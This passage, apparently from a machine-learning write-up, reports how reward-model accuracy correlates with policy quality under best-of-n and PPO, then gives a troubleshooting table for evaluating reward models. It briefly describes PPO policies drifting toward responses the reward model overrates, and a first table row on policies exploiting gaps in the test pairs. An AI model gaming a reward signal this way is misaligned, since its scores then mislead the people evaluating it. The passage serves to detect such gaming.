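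The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this share was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses. It fell to 0.61 with PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. For maths prompts under PPO, the correlation was only about 0.15. The PPO runs had no drift penalty, so ordinary RLHF might show a closer link. Accuracy was a better predictor when the test set had more responses per prompt, even with the same number of annotations.

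PPO weakens the link because it pushes the policy towards responses the reward model overrates, and the test pairs may include no responses of that kind.

The team should therefore treat the 500 fixed pairs as a cheap way to reject bad reward models, and let the comparison between finished policies decide what to release. If the results don't add up, the pattern often suggests where to look:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
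|---|---|---|
| The reward model's accuracy rises, but people don't prefer the new policy | The policy exploits something the test pairs don't contain | Read the 50 responses with the highest scores, and compare their length and formatting with the old policy's |
| The judge prefers the new policy far more often than people do | The judge shares a bias with the training labels | Repeat the comparison with an unrelated judge and with responses of equal length |
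| Repeated originals do as well as paraphrases | Longer training produced the gain | Train the baseline for longer and leave out the paraphrases |
| Accuracy is high on held-out seed prompts but ordinary on newly logged ones | Paraphrases of test prompts leaked into training | Trace each test prompt's relatives and split the data again |
| Rewording a prompt changes the ranking | The reward model reacts to surface wording, or the paraphrase changed the meaning | Read 50 of the changed cases beside both responses |
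| The ranking stays the same when the request changes | The reward model ignores the prompt | Score the same responses under prompts that call for different ones |
| Labels on hard pairs make no difference | AI labels outnumber them, or people disagree on those pairs too | Give the human labels more weight, then have a second person label 100 of the pairs |
| Planning improves and other tasks get worse | The new pairs shifted the mix or contradict older labels | Compare results task by task, then retrain with half the new pairs |
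| Copies of the same run differ as much as different runs do | The effect is smaller than the noise | Repeat the runs or collect more test labels before changing the data |
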